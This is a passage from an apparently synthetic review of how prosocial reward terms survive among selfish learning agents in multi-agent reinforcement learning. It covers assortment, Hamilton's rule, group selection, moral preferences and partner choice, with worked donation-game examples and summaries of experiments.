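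Both versions gave every agent perfect information about the others' rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise or deception as a next step. Mohamed and colleagues have since relaxed part of this assumption by having agents estimate one another's rewards. Their method works best when all agents get the same reward for the same event. If rewards differ, an agent's estimate may be wrong because it is based on the reward the agent itself would have received in the other's place.

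Their results suggest that perfect information matters more in some games than in others. Estimates were good enough in *Cleanup*, but in a version of *Harvest* the agents with the true rewards produced the most. The large penalty for being hit by the beam dominated what agents learned about rewards in that game, which made their estimates less accurate. But almost all of the extra production went to one agent, so better information did not make the group better off. Social preferences stayed fixed in these experiments, so they did not test whether selection would favour those preferences when agents have to estimate one another's rewards.

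### Rewards based on kinship

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) later built the evolutionary logic into the reward itself. Each agent has a list of artificial genes, and its altruism weight towards another agent equals the fraction of genes they share. The usual threshold for cooperating in the donation game, a weight above c/b, then becomes Hamilton's rule, which describes when biologists expect animals to help their relatives.

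Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 learners, one for each possible combination of six two-valued genes. The learners could recognise individual opponents but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with close relatives and defect against distant ones, as the rule predicts. With b = 3 and c = 1, a learner should cooperate with the 41 of its 63 opponents that share at least three of its genes. When the learners learned only from their own payoffs, they all defected.

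In this set-up, no agent exploits another once learning is complete, because any two agents have the same weight towards each other, so either both prefer to cooperate or both prefer to defect. This protection depends on every agent using the same reward formula. The genes only determine the weights, so a selfish learner with the same genes as the residents would receive their cooperation and give nothing back.

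The experiments did not copy or mutate agents. Rosseau and colleagues propose a larger simulated world in which agents reproduce and their genes mutate. A mutation could make an agent genetically less similar to its relatives, but they would become correspondingly less altruistic towards it. This world would never produce the impostor that poses the greatest threat unless the reward formula itself could mutate.

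The closest earlier work is *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), which also bases rewards on kinship. Rosseau and colleagues report that its agents learned to survive and reproduce in populations that changed in size, but in a setting with teams. The paper's reward formula is also derived from an assumption about what evolution favours, so it did not have to outcompete a selfish one.

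### Simulations with births and deaths

Other researchers have let reward functions compete without an experimenter scoring them. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), agents learn during their lives, die of hunger or old age, and pass their reward functions to their offspring with small mutations. A reward function spreads if agents that have it leave more offspring.

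*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) extends this approach to prey and predators. The evolving rewards cover eating, moving, and seeing prey or predators. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear. In some runs, prey instead evolved positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey. The reward for seeing other prey encouraged them to form groups. Fear became stronger when predators were better hunters, but scarcer food had little effect on it.

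Selfish mutants can arise in these populations, since an animal with no interest in company can be born into a sociable group. But the social reward here is for seeing other prey, whatever happens to them. Staying close to others may protect an animal with little downside, so this behavior can evolve because it benefits the animal itself. Its evolution does not show that a reward for other agents' gains would survive when acting on it lowers an agent's own payoff.

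*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024) calculates the chance that a new type of learner takes over a population, which is close to the question of invasion. But the types differ in how randomly they choose actions, not in how they value others' rewards. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies large populations of learners but deliberately leaves out copying, so agents change only by learning.

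### Searching for rewards with a designer's score

A designer can also search for a prosocial term without competition between agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) starts with selfish agents and increases the share of reward they exchange until they begin to act for the group. This method finds the smallest share that works if everyone accepts it, but it does not show what happens if one agent keeps all of its reward.

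Language models have made broader searches practical. *R²E* (2026) describes an earlier system, Eureka, which has a language model write reward functions, trains agents on them and revises the functions based on the results. *EvoNav* (2026) uses a similar process for robot navigation. It discards poor candidates using simple rules and trial runs that need little compute, then runs full training on the best ones. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model directly writes the behaviour of agents in social dilemmas. The experiments compare feedback on reward alone with feedback that includes several measures of how the group is doing.

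Such a search could easily produce prosocial terms if the designer scored candidates on the group's results. But it would favour terms that work when every agent has them, as selection did in the shared version of *Cleanup*. To find a term that can survive among selfish learners, the designer would have to include selfish learners in the trials and measure how much reward the prosocial agents earned alongside them.

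Wang and colleagues' set-up would need only small changes for such a trial. After a shared reward network has evolved, an experimenter could give one player in each group a network that always outputs zero, then copy both kinds of network according to how much their carriers earn. The zero network would probably spread in *Cleanup*, where the other players would be rewarded for feeding the player that carries it. The outcome in *Harvest* is harder to predict, because the evolved term there seems to discourage overpicking and the players can fine one another.

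## How often must prosocial agents meet one another to survive?

Altruists can survive among selfish agents even when no agent can see another's motives, provided altruists meet one another more often than they would by chance. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an altruist's chance of meeting an altruist must exceed a selfish agent's chance by more than about 33 percentage points, for example 60% versus 20%. Family ties, shared code, slow mixing and reputations can all create a gap that large, while migration and the growth of selfish types within groups narrow it.

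### The assortment condition

Let altruists, who always cooperate, make up a share x of a large population. Assortment, r, is the difference between an altruist's chance of meeting an altruist and a selfish agent's chance of doing so. One way to picture it is that each agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. An altruist then meets another altruist with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a selfish agent meets one with probability (1 − r)x. Average extrinsic rewards are

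altruist: b · [r + (1 − r)x] − c

selfish agent: b · (1 − r)x

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the altruist's advantage, rb − c. The x cancels out, so altruists spread if r is above c/b (1/3 here), whether they are rare or common. With r = 0.5, they earn half a point more than selfish agents, and under the replicator equation they would grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 18 units of time. With r = 0.2, they earn 0.4 points less and would fall from 99% to 1% in about 23 units.

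An agent in this game cooperates when its altruism weight w exceeds c/b, the same threshold that r must exceed for cooperation to help its type spread. An agent with w = 0.5 in a population with r = 0.2 therefore cooperates, but its type dies out.

A weight can also be too high for the level of assortment. Suppose r is 0.5 and agents sometimes play a second donation game in which the benefit is only 1.5. Agents with w = 0.9 cooperate in both games, and in the second they earn 0.25 less per encounter than agents that defect. Agents with w = 0.5 cooperate only in the first game, so they displace the more generous agents. If the games vary enough, the best weight is w = r.

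### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton arrived at the same condition in 1964 while trying to explain why animals help their relatives. As *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* states it, a gene for cooperating spreads if c is less than b times r, where r is relatedness, the probability that genes at the same place in the cooperator's and recipient's genomes are copies of one ancestral gene. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings, so with b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling.

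Shared ancestry is only one way to get a positive r. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* also defines r using observable traits, as the covariance between two partners' traits divided by the variance of the trait. With two types of agent, this ratio equals the difference in meeting probabilities used above. It is zero when partners are no more alike than two random members of the population, even if the whole population is similar. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of the rule also covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a gene recognise and help one another without being relatives.

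Biologists often warn that Hamilton's rule needs strong assumptions, such as weak selection and genes whose effects don't interact. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on evolving robots that violated several of these assumptions, and the rule still accurately predicted when altruism would evolve. However, the costs and benefits of helping were additive in that experiment, as they are in the donation game.

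There may be no single threshold when the effects of the two players' choices on their payoffs don't simply add up. In the prisoner's dilemma that Salahshour and Couzin studied, mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Suppose agents are matched with their own type with probability r and otherwise with a random member of the population. If almost everyone cooperates, rare defectors average 5(1 − r) + r, which is less than the cooperators' 4.5 when r is above 1/8. If almost everyone defects, rare cooperators average 4.5r, which is more than the defectors' 1 only when r is above 2/9. With r between 1/8 and 2/9, cooperation survives if it is already established but cannot spread when it is rare.

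### Where assortment comes from

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) calculates r for several kinds of social life. Children who inherit their preferences from their parents have r = 1/2 with full siblings. If each child instead copies a parent with probability ρ and a random adult otherwise, r between siblings drops to ρ²/2, because their preferences are related only if both copy a parent. Copying a parent four times in five gives r = 0.32, just below the 1/3 that altruism needs when b = 3 and c = 1.

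Another of their examples concerns graduates who learn their business values at school. If a graduate partners with a schoolmate with probability v and with a random graduate otherwise, r equals v. The same calculation applies to software agents from many developers if each developer gives all its agents the same reward formula. Altruistic agents would need to meet agents from their own developer in more than a third of encounters, not counting chance meetings.

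Frequent contact among a developer's agents protects altruists only while those agents are all the same type. If a customer retrains one agent to be selfish, it still meets the altruistic agents as often as they meet each other, so the protection fails.

Slow mixing produces assortment too. Suppose agents start out in local groups, each group has one type, and a share γ of agents move to a random group before pairing up with someone there. Two partners are certain to share an origin only if both stayed, so r = (1 − γ)², and altruists spread if fewer than about 42% of agents move. (Alger and Weibull give r as 1 − γ for a similar case of hunting teams, but the steps of their argument multiply out to the square.)

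Reputation can replace a common origin as a source of assortment. Wang and colleagues' matching by recent cooperativeness worked this way, and agents can also create assortment themselves by choosing and leaving partners. But errors in the labels weaken reputational matching. Suppose a matching service labels each agent cooperative or uncooperative, gets 90% of labels right, and pairs agents that have the same label. If half the agents are altruists, r is 0.64. If 99% are altruists, r is only 0.07, because most of the agents labelled uncooperative are mislabelled altruists, and the few selfish agents mostly meet them. Altruists here increase when they make up between about 8% and 92% of the population. A few selfish agents can therefore always invade a population of altruists, but their share levels off at about 8%.

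### Two groups of ten

In group selection, groups with many altruists do better than groups with few. A small example shows that this can depend on the same condition, though group selection is often presented as a different route to altruism.

For example, two groups might each have ten agents, with nine altruists in one group and one in the other. Each altruist gives up 1 unit of payoff to provide 3, split equally among the other nine members of its group. In the first group, each altruist earns 1.67 and the selfish agent earns 3. In the second, the altruist earns −1 and each selfish agent earns 0.33. Selfish agents earn 1.33 more than altruists within each group, but across both groups altruists average 1.4 and selfish agents 0.6, because nine of the ten altruists are in the mostly altruistic group and nine of the ten selfish agents are in the mostly selfish one.

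If the groups have eight and two altruists instead, selfish agents earn more, averaging 1.07 to the altruists' 0.93. This happens because altruists now have fewer altruists among their groupmates, and selfish agents have more. With nine and one, altruists make up on average 80% of an altruist's groupmates and 20% of a selfish agent's, so r is 0.6. With eight and two, the figures are 64% and 36%, so r is 0.29. In both cases, altruists' average earnings minus selfish agents' average earnings is exactly 3r − 1, which is negative when r is below 1/3.

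Suppose each agent now leaves a number of copies equal to its earnings plus 2, which keeps the number from being negative. If the first group starts with nine altruists among its ten agents and the second with one among ten, the altruists' share falls from 90% to 87% in the first group and from 10% to 5% in the second. But the first group grows to 38 agents and the second only to 22, so altruists rise from 50% to 57% of the whole population.

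### Selection between and within groups

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates these two effects. If group g has an altruist share x_g and an average fitness W_g, and W is the average fitness of the whole population, then the change in the overall share of altruists, Δx, satisfies

W · Δx = Cov(W_g, x_g) + E(W_g · Δx_g)

The covariance is large when groups with more altruists have higher average fitness, so it measures selection between groups. The second term averages the changes inside the groups, weighted by each group's fitness, and measures selection within them. For the two examples:

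| | Nine and one altruists | Eight and two altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Assortment r | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Selection between groups | +0.32 | +0.18 |
| Selection within groups | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Total | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| Altruists' share after copying | 56.7% | 48.9% |

The total also equals x(1 − x)(rb − c), which is 0.25 × 0.8 in the first column. The Price equation adds up the same earnings as the assortment condition but sorts them by group. As groups become more alike, the between-group term shrinks, the within-group loss grows, and r falls.

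The altruists receive nothing from their own gifts, which makes it harder for their altruism to spread. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* distinguishes this strong altruism, which leaves an agent worse off in absolute terms, from weak altruism, which leaves it worse off only compared with its groupmates. For example, an agent is weakly altruistic if it gives up 1 point to create 15, split equally among all ten members of its group, including itself. It gains 0.5 points, while the others gain 1.5 each. Selfish members still earn more than the altruist, but weak altruism can spread even when groups form at random, whereas strong altruism needs assortment. Cleaning the river in *Cleanup* is strong altruism as long as others are cleaning too, because the agent would then earn more in the orchard.

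### How groups lose their differences

Selfish members multiply faster than altruists in every group, so the difference between groups doesn't last unless something restores it. If the groups that start with nine altruists and one altruist keep growing by the same copying rule and never mix, altruists rise to about 68% of the population after four rounds, then fall below half by the eighth. By then nearly everyone belongs to the group that started with nine altruists, and selfish agents are replacing the altruists there.

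Migration acts faster. If a quarter of all agents move to a randomly chosen group, the altruist shares of 90% and 10% become 80% and 20% on average, which turns the altruists' advantage into a disadvantage. Complete mixing is even worse for them. When a large population that is half altruists forms random groups of ten, some groups get more altruists by chance, so selection between groups contributes +0.05, but selection within groups contributes −0.30.

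Groups must also be able to turn their higher earnings into more copies. Suppose the experimenter cuts each group back to ten after copying and fills the places only from that group's own members. Altruists then fall from 50% to about 46% overall, even though r was 0.6, because the richer group cannot expand. Slow mixing keeps relatives together but also makes them compete for the same places, which biologists call kin competition. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* adds a term for this competition to Hamilton's rule. The term grows with the chance that offspring stay and win a place locally. An engineer who copies the best agents within each team and keeps every team the same size would create the strongest form of kin competition.

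Selfish members can sometimes help cooperation last. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* describes a model in which cheaters reproduce faster within groups, while groups with more cooperators survive more often. In some conditions, the cooperators lasted only if cheaters appeared.

### Groups that split

Forming new groups can restore the differences between groups that disappear as selfish agents spread. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population divided into m groups of at most n agents. Agents play the donation game within their group, those with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and offspring join their parent's group. A group that reaches n agents can split in two, and another group then disappears to keep the number of groups at m. Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often, although selection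 acts directly only on individual reproduction.

Traulsen and Nowak find that group selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m

"Favours" here means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over eventually than it would be if payoffs had no effect. The formula assumes that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, that groups rarely split, and that nobody migrates, although the model can be extended to include migration. With b/c = 3, the maximum group size must be less than twice the number of groups, so a population with groups of up to ten agents would need at least six groups. With only two such groups, b/c would have to be above 6.

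The two-group example got by with a ratio of 3 because it started out with the altruists already concentrated in one group. In the splitting model, that concentration has to arise by chance from a single cooperator. Small groups help because a cooperator is more likely to take over its own group by luck, and having many groups gives selection between them more to work on. Rearranging the condition gives

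b · m/(m + n) > c

which has the form of Hamilton's rule with r = m/(m + n). For ten groups of up to ten agents, that value is 0.5.

### One explanation or two?

Traulsen and Nowak resisted interpreting their result as kin selection, and other biologists objected. The argument is much older than their model. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that traits said to be good for the group usually had simpler explanations at the level of individuals. They thought group selection needed special conditions, such as small groups and little migration. Later supporters of multilevel selection gave up the claim that traits evolve for the good of the group, and asked how much of a given change comes from selection at each level.

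Many biologists now regard kin selection and this newer form of group selection as two ways of doing the same calculation. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, for example, calls them equivalent but rejects the older group selection argument because it ignored how traits that disadvantage their carriers become less common within groups. The two-group example supports this view as far as prediction goes, since both methods give the same total.

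The case against treating them as one explanation is that identical totals can have different causes. For example, a trait might earn its owner 2 points and affect nobody else. If one group of ten has nine owners and the other has one, the Price equation gives +0.32 for selection between groups, as it did for the altruists. But no agent here benefits from its groupmates, and one group earns more only because it has more owners. Contextual analysis, an alternative method, separately estimates how an agent's earnings depend on its own type and on the make-up of its group. It gives a group effect of zero for this private trait and a large, positive one for the altruists.

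In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) reviewed 94 studies from this debate. Of the 68 that discussed equivalence, 12 accepted it without qualification, 3 rejected it, 14 accepted the mathematics but held that the explanations differ, and 39 made the answer depend on the case or the formulation. One author assigned all the categories, so the exact counts are open to question, but strikingly few studies rejected equivalence outright.

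Martins and Nomura also separate two questions that people often confuse in this debate. One is whether a type of individual becomes more common in a population divided into groups, and the other is whether a type of group becomes more common. Both questions can arise with learning agents. A developer who copies agents according to their own earnings is selecting individuals, even if the agents work in teams, while one who copies or deletes whole teams is selecting groups. In the second case, a selfish member survives only if its team does.

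### A preference for doing what everyone should do

Under random matching and hidden motives, selection leads back to selfish behaviour. Alger and Weibull kept the motives hidden but allowed assortment, and found that selection then favours a preference that is partly selfish and partly moral. Write π(x, y) for the extrinsic reward an agent gets from action x when its partner chooses y. An agent with this preference maximises

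u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first part is the agent's actual reward. The second is the reward it would get if its partner acted the same way. Alger and Weibull call such an agent *homo moralis* and κ its degree of morality. The agent is selfish when κ = 0, and when κ = 1 it follows a version of Kant's principle that one should act only in ways one could want everybody to act.

Their main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the assortment: κ = r. To see why, suppose all residents choose x and a rare newcomer type chooses y. A newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − r and its own type with probability r, so on average it earns

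(1 − r) · π(y, x) + r · π(y, y)

A resident with κ = r maximises this same quantity when its partner chooses x. The residents have therefore picked the action that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best match them. If residents have a different κ and behave differently as a result, some other action earns more, and a newcomer committed to that action can invade.

The proof assumes a very large population, extremely rare newcomers, and agents that play an equilibrium given how common each type is. It also requires the residents to have a single best action. Types that behave just like the residents earn the same and can become more common by chance, so selection determines the behaviour more firmly than the formula that produces it. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a later survey by Alger and Weibull (2018), extends the result to larger groups. In these groups,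 the agent imagines some of the others copying its action, with probabilities that match the assortment.

In Bester and Güth's effort game with k = 0.5, m = 1 and r = 1/3, the stable effort is 0.75 and each agent earns 0.469, compared with 0.444 in a selfish population. Random matching produced the same result when altruism was visible, but here agents don't need to know each other's motives.

### Moral agents and altruists

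An altruist gives weight to its partner's reward, while a moral agent in Alger and Weibull's sense instead gives weight to what would happen if both did the same thing. In the donation game, the two behave alike. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate, so a moral agent with κ above 1/3 always cooperates, as does an altruist with w above 1/3. A selfish partner can exploit either. In the effort game, a group of moral agents also settles on the same effort as a group of altruists if κ = w.

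Altruists and moral agents behave differently in the stag hunt. Two hunters get 2 each, a forager gets 1, and a lone hunter gets −2. If an altruist's partner forages, the altruist would lose 3 points by hunting and the partner would gain nothing, so the altruist forages too, however much weight it gives its partner's payoff. A moral agent values foraging at 1 and hunting at −2(1 − κ) + 2κ, so it hunts if κ is above 3/4. Rare hunters also need r above 3/4 to spread among foragers. Moral agents with κ = r can therefore move a population from foraging to hunting when selection would favor hunting, while altruists would keep foraging.

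The altruist does better than the fully moral agent when somebody needs to act differently from everyone else. Alger and Weibull discuss an example, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two agents each get a small reward, say 0.5, if both choose the first of two actions, and nothing if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one that chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose a visitor arrives among people who always choose the first action. A selfish visitor chooses the second, as an altruist would, and its partner gets 2. A fully moral visitor follows the rule that would be best if both agents followed it, which is to choose the first action 60% of the time, and its partner gets 1.1 on average. *Cleanup* also needs some agents to clean while others eat. A moral reward there would have to apply to a rule such as "take turns cleaning", because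 the group would do badly if everyone did the same job all the time.

Moral preferences have another advantage for a designer. When motives are hidden, κ depends only on who meets whom, whereas the stable altruism weight under visible motives also depends on the game. Alger and Weibull's 2018 survey gives a condition for combining visibility with assortment. In the effort game with k = 0.5 and r = 1/3, it implies a weight of about 0.66, twice what either produces alone. In the market game, where k = −1 and visibility favours spite, r = 1/3 raises the weight from −0.33 to −0.12, and r = 1/2 raises it to zero.

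Agents usually take part in more than one kind of encounter, and assortment may be high in some and low in others. Alger and Weibull expect selection to produce a separate degree of morality for each kind, so that the same person is quite moral within the family and nearly selfish in an anonymous market. A fixed weight on the prosocial reward term can't adjust in this way, so if a developer trains an agent among its siblings and then deploys it among strangers, the weight that suited training will be too high in deployment.

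### Rewards based on shared genes

Rosseau and colleagues gave learning agents a gene-based reward that comes close to setting w = r. Agents that could recognise their opponents cooperated as Hamilton's rule predicts. In a second experiment, Rosseau and colleagues removed this ability and tested whether slow mixing could replace it.

Rosseau and colleagues placed 64 learners in eight communities of eight. Members of a community had identical genes, and each community had a different combination of three two-valued genes. The learners played prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours on a network and had to treat all neighbours alike. They varied the likelihood of links between communities relative to links within them, but kept the average number of neighbours at nine. If outside links are a tenth as likely, for example, a learner has about five neighbours from its own community and four from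 elsewhere.

Cooperation was more common with the gene-based reward than without it, and it increased when communities were more separate or when b/c was higher. Some cooperation also appeared among learners that received only their own payoffs. Learners explored less over time in these experiments, so some may have stopped before discovering that defecting gave a higher payoff.

The agreement with Hamilton's rule is weaker evidence than it seems. The reward formula already contains the rule, with genetic similarity in place of relatedness, so the experiments mainly show that the learners can maximise the reward they receive. Similarity also differs from relatedness. Two agents with random two-valued genes match on half of them on average, which gives a weight of 0.5, but their relatedness under Hamilton's rule is zero.

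This would matter a great deal if agents were copied according to their earnings. In the first experiment, when b = 3 and c = 1, a learner should help 41 opponents. Measured against the population average, helping would make the learner's genes more common only with the 6 opponents that share five of its six genes. Helping the 15 that share four would make no difference, and helping the 20 that share three would make the learner's genes rarer. Selection would therefore favour a stricter formula that subtracts the average similarity first.

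A selfish newcomer would be a harder test. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and all 64 learners cooperate, each with five neighbours inside its community and four outside. Each learner then earns 18 per round. A selfish learner that replaced one of them would earn 27. But if its copies took over the whole community, each would earn only 12, all from outside neighbours, while learners in the other communities would still earn about 16. The outcome would depend on whether copies stayed in their own community and whether successful communities could replace others.

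## Does choosing and leaving partners protect prosocial agents?

Partner choice protects cooperation better than it protects a prosocial reward term. When agents can pick cooperative partners and leave bad ones, altruists can do well even if nothing else groups them together. But this can also give selfish learners a reason to cooperate, and a selfish learner that cooperates earns as much as an altruist. Prosocial agents also choose partners by their own learned reward, so they sometimes choose agents that exploit them.

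### Two ways that leaving helps

The usual models of repeated games fix the chance that a pair will play again. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, point out that individuals often have some control over this chance. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025), in *Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation*, argue that in most real-life repeated interactions, people can leave a partner and find another.

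Under out-for-tat, a simple rule for leaving, an agent stays with its partner if both cooperated and otherwise leaves. Suppose altruists and selfish agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Pairs with a defector split up after one round, pairs of cooperators last ten rounds on average, and free agents immediately get a new random partner. If altruists make up a fraction q of the free agents, a selfish agent plays with an altruist in a fraction q of its rounds. For an altruist, the fraction is 10q/(1 + 9q), because its matches with other altruists last ten times as long as its matches with selfish agents. With q = 0.2, these fractions are 20% and 71%, so selfish agents earn 0.6 per round and altruists earn 1.14.

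The gap between the two shares is the assortment r, which must exceed 1/3 here for altruists to increase. Agents can create assortment just by leaving partners, without knowing anything about new ones. But altruists increase only when they make up between about 9% and 91% of the population. Below 9%, too few are free to find one another. Above 91%, a defector that loses one partner quickly finds another to exploit, so a small selfish minority persists.

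Slower searching makes it harder for defectors to move on. Suppose an agent spends one round alone, earning nothing, whenever it needs a new partner. When nearly everyone else is an altruist, an altruist averages 1.82 per round because it spends only one round in eleven searching. A defector spends every other round searching and averages 1.5, so it can no longer invade. An average delay of about 0.6 rounds would be enough to prevent invasion.

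A selfish agent in that population that cooperated would earn the same 1.82 as the altruists. Partner choice therefore also helps by giving selfish learners a reason to cooperate, since an agent that defects loses its good partners. The delay needed to protect altruists from defectors is exactly the delay at which a selfish learner earns more by cooperating than by defecting.

Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues note in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* that population size matters in a similar way. Defectors may escape punishment in a large population by moving from partner to partner, but they risk isolation in a small one. Most of the simulated populations evolved to nearly full cooperation. But when agents tolerated few defections, or when they lost little by refusing partners and being alone, some populations ended up with every agent isolated.

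### Competing to be chosen

A favour can benefit the giver because the recipient repays it or because it attracts better partners. Campenni and Schino (2014), in *Partner choice promotes cooperation*, write that theorists focused on repayment within pairs and often neglected partner choice.

When animals or people choose their partners, they form a market in which generous partners are in demand. Individuals may then compete to appear more generous than their rivals, which biologists call competitive altruism. *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling* (Hopkins, 2014) combines this idea with mentalizing, the ability to understand what others are thinking. Altruists with this ability gain a larger advantage over non-altruists if they can send a costly signal of their type, as long as the signal brings them better partners. An earlier version, *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing and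 Signalling*, adds that once altruists are established, mutants with the same mentalizing ability but no altruism cannot displace them. This claim is stronger than showing that generous behaviour lasts, because it concerns the altruistic preference itself.

Generosity alone does not easily produce this result. Suppose an agent has to give away g points in public to win a partner, who then cooperates until the agent defects. The relationship lasts ten rounds on average if the agent never defects. An altruist gets 20 − g from it. A selfish agent that defects immediately gets 3 − g, so a gift of between 3 and 20 points deters it and still leaves the altruist with a gain. But a selfish agent can also give the gift and keep cooperating, for the same 20 − g. The signal favours the altruistic preference only if altruists lose less by giving the gift or gain more from the partners it attracts. One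 such explanation from biology is that generosity signals good genes, because a healthier animal can spare more.

### Selfish learners that choose their partners

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that partner choice can produce cooperation without a prosocial reward term. In each episode, every selfish learner saw what the others had done in their last game, chose one of them, and played a prisoner's dilemma with it. The chosen agent could not refuse. Two cooperators got 3 each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one agent defected, it got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

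At first, nearly all the agents learned to defect. From about episode 2,500, they learned to choose recent cooperators and exploit them. From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell as more agents adopted tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action. By episode 10,000, 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game, and mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. After 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation. When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

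The agents acted at random in 5% of games. With more random actions, they went through these phases faster but ended up less cooperative. With too few, they never reached stable cooperation, even after twice as many episodes.

The agents that always cooperated earned the most. A tit-for-tat agent that punished a defector looked like a defector in the next episode, so others were less likely to choose it. Unconditional cooperators avoided this loss and left the punishing to others. An altruist with a large enough weight would behave the same way, so it could do well among selfish learners that retaliate. But Anastassacos and colleagues found that cooperation depended on having enough retaliators. If altruists replaced too many of them, defection would become worthwhile again.

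The payoffs may also have made it easier for cooperation to start. Subtracting 1 from each payoff gives the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The subtraction makes no difference when everyone plays equally often, but here popular agents played more games. A cooperator that an exploiter chose got 0 for the extra game, whereas in the donation game it would have lost a point. Cooperators were popular with exploiters early on, and in the donation game that popularity would have lowered their earnings.

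### Partner choice and punishment together

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, combined partner choice with punishment. Groups of five learners, none with a prosocial term, played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and pairs stayed together for a whole episode. Agents either chose partners by their reputation scores or got random ones. After each round, they could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent in another pair (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the set-up. Agents gained reputation by cooperating and by punishing defectors, and lost it by defecting and by punishing cooperators.

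Cooperation depended on whether punishing a defector raised the punisher's own reward. When punishing lowered that reward by 3 points overall, agents didn't learn to punish, and cooperation failed with or without partner choice. When a bonus turned the loss into a gain of 2 points, cooperation was high in every set-up. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both produced the most. Direct punishment with partner choice gave the highest total reward, because agents in that set-up mostly stopped punishing cooperators by mistake.

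In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, partner choice raised cooperation and made it steadier when agents used direct punishment, but slowed learning slightly when they used third-party punishment. They did not test partner choice without punishment, so their results cannot show whether partner choice or punishment works better.

Still, the learners without a bonus did not learn to cooperate even though they could choose their partners, so partner choice alone may not be enough. One possible reason is that a defector kept its partner for ten rounds, so the loss of the partner came late. Another is that agents made at least a fifth of their punishment decisions at random, so cooperators kept losing points to undeserved punishment.

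### What prosocial agents look for in a partner

Tennant and colleagues used the same payoffs as Anastassacos and colleagues, and a similar method of partner choice, in mixed populations of 16 learners. The norm-following agents fared worst. In the population where they were the majority, they cooperated almost every time but preferred to play with defectors, most of all agents rewarded for every defection and agents that tried to minimise the total payoff. Both kinds exploited them and earned especially high extrinsic rewards.

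The agent prefers recent defectors as partners because it is penalized 5 points for defecting against a recent cooperator. Agents sometimes act at random, so even a norm-following agent defects by accident in about one game in forty. Choosing recent cooperators therefore lowers the reward it learns from by about 0.125 per game, and choosing recent defectors avoids this loss. The agent gives up extrinsic reward by choosing defectors, but that reward has no effect on what it learns.

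The other reward formulas lead to different preferences. If each agent takes its best action, its learned reward per game is:

| Agent | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 | Cooperator |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | Cooperator |
| Kind | 5 | 5 | No preference |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | One whose action it can match |
| Norm-following | 0, or −5 after an accidental defection | 0 | Recent defector |

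Partner choice can protect a prosocial agent only if the agent's reward makes it prefer cooperators. Partner choice therefore does little for the kind agent and harms the norm-following one.

In the mostly selfish population, the selfish agents often chose norm-following, kind and utilitarian partners. They also chose agents with a reward for inequality, probably because those agents learned to cooperate with defectors. Many of the other types chose selfish agents about as often as they chose anyone else, so defectors easily found partners. Across the nine populations, prosocial agents generally earned less extrinsic reward than selfish and antisocial ones.

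Partner choice did little to make selfish agents cooperate in these populations. When utilitarian or kind agents were the majority, about 70% of all actions were cooperative, but the selfish agents still mostly defected. Selfish agents cooperated most when equality agents were the majority, close to 40% of the time. An agent that defects loses partners only if the others avoid defectors, and several of the moral types had no reason to avoid them.

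A large altruism weight can also make an agent slow to leave a partner who exploits it. In the donation game, an altruist with w = 1 gets a learned reward of 4 per round with a cooperator and 2 with a defector. If finding a new partner takes a round in which the altruist gets nothing, and fewer than one in ten free agents cooperate, it gets more learned reward by staying with a defector than by leaving. With w = 0.5, staying brings more learned reward only when fewer than one in fifty free agents cooperate.

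### When leaving makes selfish learners cooperate

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives when a leaving rule makes selfish learners more cooperative. Its mean-field analysis follows the distribution of behaviour in a large population instead of tracking each agent. Each agent has a single probability, y, of cooperating with any partner. After a fixed number of rounds, it updates y by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them.

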